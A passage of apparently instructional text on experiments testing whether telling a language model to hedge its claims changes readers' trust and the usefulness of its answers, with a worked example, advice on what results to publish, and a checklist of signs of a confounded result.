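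In the separate test of written histories, people choose the hedged version 44% of the time (40.5% to 47.5%), and it contains 7.5 facts on average, compared with 9 in the placebo version. The instruction to hedge therefore made the histories somewhat less useful, probably in part because they contain fewer facts. The society decides to let the model write freely and to add hedges afterwards only to the least certain claims. This conclusion applies to leaflets and to a model that is right about 60% of the time, and a more accurate model would need a new test.

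The published results should show, for each arm, how often readers accepted right answers and wrong answers, and how many hedges each kind contained. They should also include the number of claims, the results with and without adjustment for length, the readers' prior knowledge, everyone excluded, and any departure from the plan. Publishing the full prompts and answers allows others to check whether the placebo was neutral.

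### Signs of a confounded result

- The only comparison is between hedged and unconstrained answers, with no placebo.
- The hedged and unhedged versions contain different underlying answers, or one has more correct answers than the other.
- The hedges fall mostly on difficult questions, and nobody compared them with the same hedges in other places.
- The main result is overall agreement or trust, without separate figures for right and wrong answers.
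- The model was right, or wrong, about nearly everything it was asked.
- The constraint shortened the answers, and only length-adjusted or per-word scores appear.
- The sample size counts every judgement as independent, although many concern the same question or come from the same person.
- The paper reports one favourable measure out of several and gives no sign that the researchers chose it in advance.
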